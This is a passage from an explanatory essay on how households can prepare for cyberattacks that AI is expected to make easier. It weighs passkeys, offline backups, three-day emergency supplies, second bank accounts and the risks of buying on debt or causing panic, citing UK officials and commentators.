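| Installing updates promptly | Attacks through flaws the maker has fixed | Attacks through unpatched flaws, or on devices too old for updates |
| Passkeys | Fake login pages and stolen passwords | A break-in at the company, or an intruder already on the device |
| A different password for every account | A leak at one site opening accounts elsewhere | The leak itself |
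| An offline copy of important files | Permanent loss through ransomware, lockout or a site's closure | Thieves reading or publishing the files |
| Taking home devices off the open internet | Automated searches for exposed equipment | Malicious links and attachments that someone opens |

A passkey replaces a password with a secret key stored on the owner's device or in their password manager. The key is used only on the real website, so a fake bank login page can't capture it. A code sent by text message is weaker, because a victim can be tricked into typing it into the fake page, but it still stops someone who has only the password. Many people would need to protect their email first, since anyone who controls it can reset the passwords to many of their other accounts.

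An offline copy has to be on a drive that stays unplugged between backups, because ransomware can lock a connected drive along with the computer. The copy also helps if an update goes wrong, so it's less risky to install updates as soon as they arrive.

None of this protects data that a company has already lost. Gupta (2026), in *A digital security checklist for the AI age*, writes that readers' data is "undoubtedly leaked somewhere" and that email providers and banks are increasingly likely to get hacked. The customers whose records leaked from Korean banks could not have prevented the leak with better passwords. They could only have limited the damage afterwards, for example by distrusting callers who knew their income.

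Miessler recommends first listing everything one has put online, since attackers' AI tools search constantly and find forgotten servers first. He wrote this for people who run websites and apps, but a household could do the same for old accounts, and for cameras and storage drives it can reach from outside the home. He then suggests hiding as much as possible behind services that admit only approved devices. He concedes that attackers could break into those services too, but expects many people would notice quickly.

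Miessler also wants people to move their most sensitive logins from small security companies to the big platforms they already use. Small companies that hold many people's passwords are attractive targets and can't afford the same defences. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worries about the big platforms. His *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* (2026) describes a man who lost his Google account in November because of a false fraud alert, and who might still be locked out if his complaint had not attracted publicity. Madhavapeddy prefers a dedicated email provider that customers can reach when something goes wrong.

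A small company may be more likely to let a thief into an account, while a very large one may be more likely to lock the owner out with nobody to call. Someone can reduce both risks by signing in through a large platform while keeping a recovery address with another provider and an offline copy of anything irreplaceable. The recovery address needs equally good protection, or it becomes the easiest way into the main account.

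Madhavapeddy has helped run his own mail server since the 1990s and hopes AI will make this easier for others. For most people, running one would be a bad idea in the near future, because a home server is one more exposed machine to patch. But his broader approach usefully shifts attention away from stockpiling. He asks what people should do "assuming the power stays on", and in that case they are much more likely to have an email account stolen or suspended than to lose running water.

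### Three days of supplies

Official advice on household supplies is modest and mostly older than the forecast. The British government launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026, the day after the PHP patch. It asks people to prepare for three days of disruption by keeping some bottled water and non-perishable food at home. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) gives severe weather as the reason, citing the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires, although the timing made the campaign look like a response to the emergency. More than 500 organisations had already agreed to help publicise it, so planning must have begun well before the PHP flaws became public. Much of the advice had not changed since May 2024.

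A day later the government did make the connection. It said the PHP outage, along with the heat, drought and fires, had reinforced the message, according to Reuters' *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026). Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, predicted that such incidents would become more common as AI made it easier to get past traditional defences. He also mentioned hostile states, organised crime and climate change. The advice therefore shows that ministers took AI-assisted hacking seriously, but it isn't independent support for the conference's timetable.

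Other governments chose the same three-day figure for their own reasons. France, Ireland and the Netherlands use it, and in 2025 the European Commission told EU citizens to keep a 72-hour kit that included cash and power banks. Killjoy (2026), in *Governments Are Telling Their Citizens to Get Ready for Disaster*, attributes the EU's interest to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Local guides cover even more hazards. A booklet from the Sussex Resilience Forum (2025) has chapters on 14 of them, including floods, space weather and animal diseases, with cyberattacks last.

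One kit covers all of these causes, which helps the insurance argument. The UK government's *Get prepared for emergencies*, part of the older campaign, suggests a torch, a power bank, a battery or wind-up radio, and enough medication for several days. People who use medical devices should also have paper instructions and charged backup batteries. Renfrewshire Council in Scotland recommends a bag with cash, bank cards and a passport for people who have to leave home quickly. People would need that bag more often for a fire or flood than for a cyberattack, when staying at home usually makes more sense.

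Three days of supplies is a reasonable amount for most people. Short interruptions are more common than long ones, so going from no supplies to three days' worth covers more of the risk than going from three days to two weeks, and costs less. Stannard takes a similar view in *Should you have an emergency kit?*, telling readers of the consumer organisation Which? that they don't need "prepper gear" or lots of freeze-dried food. Three days of supplies would not be enough if a large transformer were lost, but few households could store enough for that anyway.

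Joining Britain's Priority Services Register may be the most valuable step for those at greatest risk. The register is free to join, and gas, water and electricity companies use it to identify customers who may need extra help in an emergency. Someone who relies on a powered medical device would gain more from that help than from stored food.

### A second bank account

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on BBC radio on 2 December that he had two bank accounts and that others might consider doing the same. This was not government policy, although Madhavapeddy wrote the same day that "the UK advised people" to do it. IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026) reports that Downing Street called it his personal view. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *İngiltere'de siber saldırı riskine karşı vatandaşlara ikinci banka hesabı açmaları tavsiye edildi*,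 cites a spokesman who said the remark was not official advice. Narayan also urged people to update their software and use two-step login, which would help more people than a second account would.

The idea has better official support than that suggests. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks' conduct, had given similar advice in November. *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the FCA found October had the most cyber incidents of any month in a year and a half, 52% above the previous high in May 2025. October was only the second-highest month in five years, so the financial system had been through something similar before.

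The advice is also old. IT Security Guru's *Bank of England adviser* (2015) reported a recommendation that everyone have two accounts in case of a cyberattack, 11 years before Narayan made it. People can accept it without believing in an AI-driven surge. Cavaglieri's *5 reasons you need a backup bank account* gives several reasons unrelated to one, such as having a spare account if a bank freezes the main one after a scam. Rathi's warning followed a Google Cloud outage in October that affected several British banks. In a Which? survey, 48% of adults had only one current account and 47% had two or more.

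How much a second account helps depends on what the two banks share. Suppose each bank is down on two random days a year. Both will be down on the same day about once in 90 years if their systems are separate, but two days every year if they run on the same system. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes a warning from LHV Bank that many banking brands share a licence, and often computers, with a sister brand. LHV suggests checking the licence, keeping some money in the spare account, and choosing a different card network, such as Mastercard if the first card is a Visa. LHV would benefit if people opened more accounts, but the advice is sound.

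Checking the licence won't reveal every weakness that banks share. The Google Cloud outage hit several banks at once, and customers can't easily find out which cloud company their bank relies on. In an outage like that, people with some cash at home can still pay for things, as long as shops can open their tills.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of food and water | Short interruptions from any cause | Longer interruptions, or the loss of heating |
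| Torch, radio and power bank | Power cuts, and getting news when the internet fails | Calling anyone when the mobile network is down |
| Cash | Failed cards, banking apps and payment terminals | Rent and other bills that people pay online |
| Second bank account | An outage, freeze or fraud at one bank | A failure at a shared supplier, or wages that never arrive |

### Debt, alarm and other people's failures

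Not everyone can afford the preparations Mowshowitz calls "cheap". A friend with several children and little money asked Margaret Killjoy, who writes the newsletter *Birds Before the Storm*, whether to go into credit card debt to stockpile food and water. Killjoy said no and suggested spending an extra $5 to $10 on non-perishable food on each shopping trip.

The main problem with debt is that it leaves a family less able to deal with a broken car or a lost job, which for most people are much more likely than a week without power. Interest matters less. At 25% a year, a $300 kit costs $375 after twelve months, which raises the threshold only from 3% to 3.75%. Buying gradually has a smaller downside than borrowing. A household that spent an extra $10 a week on supplies from the end of October would have $240 worth by mid-April 2027, when the conference's window opens. At $5 a week it would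 have $120 worth, which is enough for the most important purchases.

Gradual buying also avoids shortages. If every household in a town bought three extra days of food over a year, the town's food sales would rise by less than 1%. If they all bought it on one afternoon, the shelves would be empty by evening, and the last people to arrive would be worse off than if nobody had prepared. Similarly, withdrawing a little cash in a quiet month does no harm, but a rush to withdraw savings could damage a bank even if it hadn't been hacked.

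Public alarm about hacking can also help criminals. In a common fraud, a caller claims to be from the victim's bank and says their savings must be moved to a new "safe" account. The claim is more believable when a minister has just recommended on the radio that people open a second account. People who follow that advice should open the account on their own initiative, never because a caller told them to.

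Killjoy welcomed the increase in preparation but not the increase in fear. Some people online had begun to suspect that governments knew of a secret threat, partly because Britain had three of its four nuclear-armed submarines at sea. Killjoy thought governments were responding to dangers already visible to everyone, including wars, extreme weather and AI-assisted hacking. The British government's published reasons fit that explanation. Madhavapeddy's remedy for the stream of worrying news is for people to choose which sites to follow through a feed reader, which collects their new posts, and so rely less on what social media shows them. This is free and leaves people better able to judge the next warning.

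A harder objection is that households are being asked to make up for other people's failures. When Narayan recommended a second account, he said that British banks were among the best protected in the world but that "each of us has to take a degree of responsibility". About a week earlier, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which no claimant could have prevented, had made online services for pensions and benefits unavailable. A second account is little use to people whose only income comes from a department that can't pay, and they are also the least likely to have savings.

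Making a supplier more reliable is often cheaper than having every customer prepare for it to fail. If a bank's million customers each spend $50 preparing for its failure, they spend $50 million in total, and the bank might have prevented the failure for a tenth of that. Household preparation is therefore a poor substitute for more reliable suppliers. It is still sensible for a customer who can't influence the bank, just as it is sensible for a cyclist to wear a helmet while campaigning for safer roads.

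The calculation for a single household also leaves out how preparation helps others. Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, said that people who can look after themselves for a few days let emergency services concentrate on those who can't. Killjoy calls people the most important resource in a crisis. After a hurricane hit western North Carolina, volunteers repaired generators and handed out food from a grocery store's freezer, and Killjoy thought Asheville fared better than the surrounding countryside.

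One disaster is weak evidence, and Killjoy admits that Asheville may be an unusual case. A hurricane also leaves the rest of the country working. Volunteers in North Carolina drove out of the mountains to fill cans at the nearest open petrol stations. If hackers had disabled a nationwide payment system, those stations might have been closed too.
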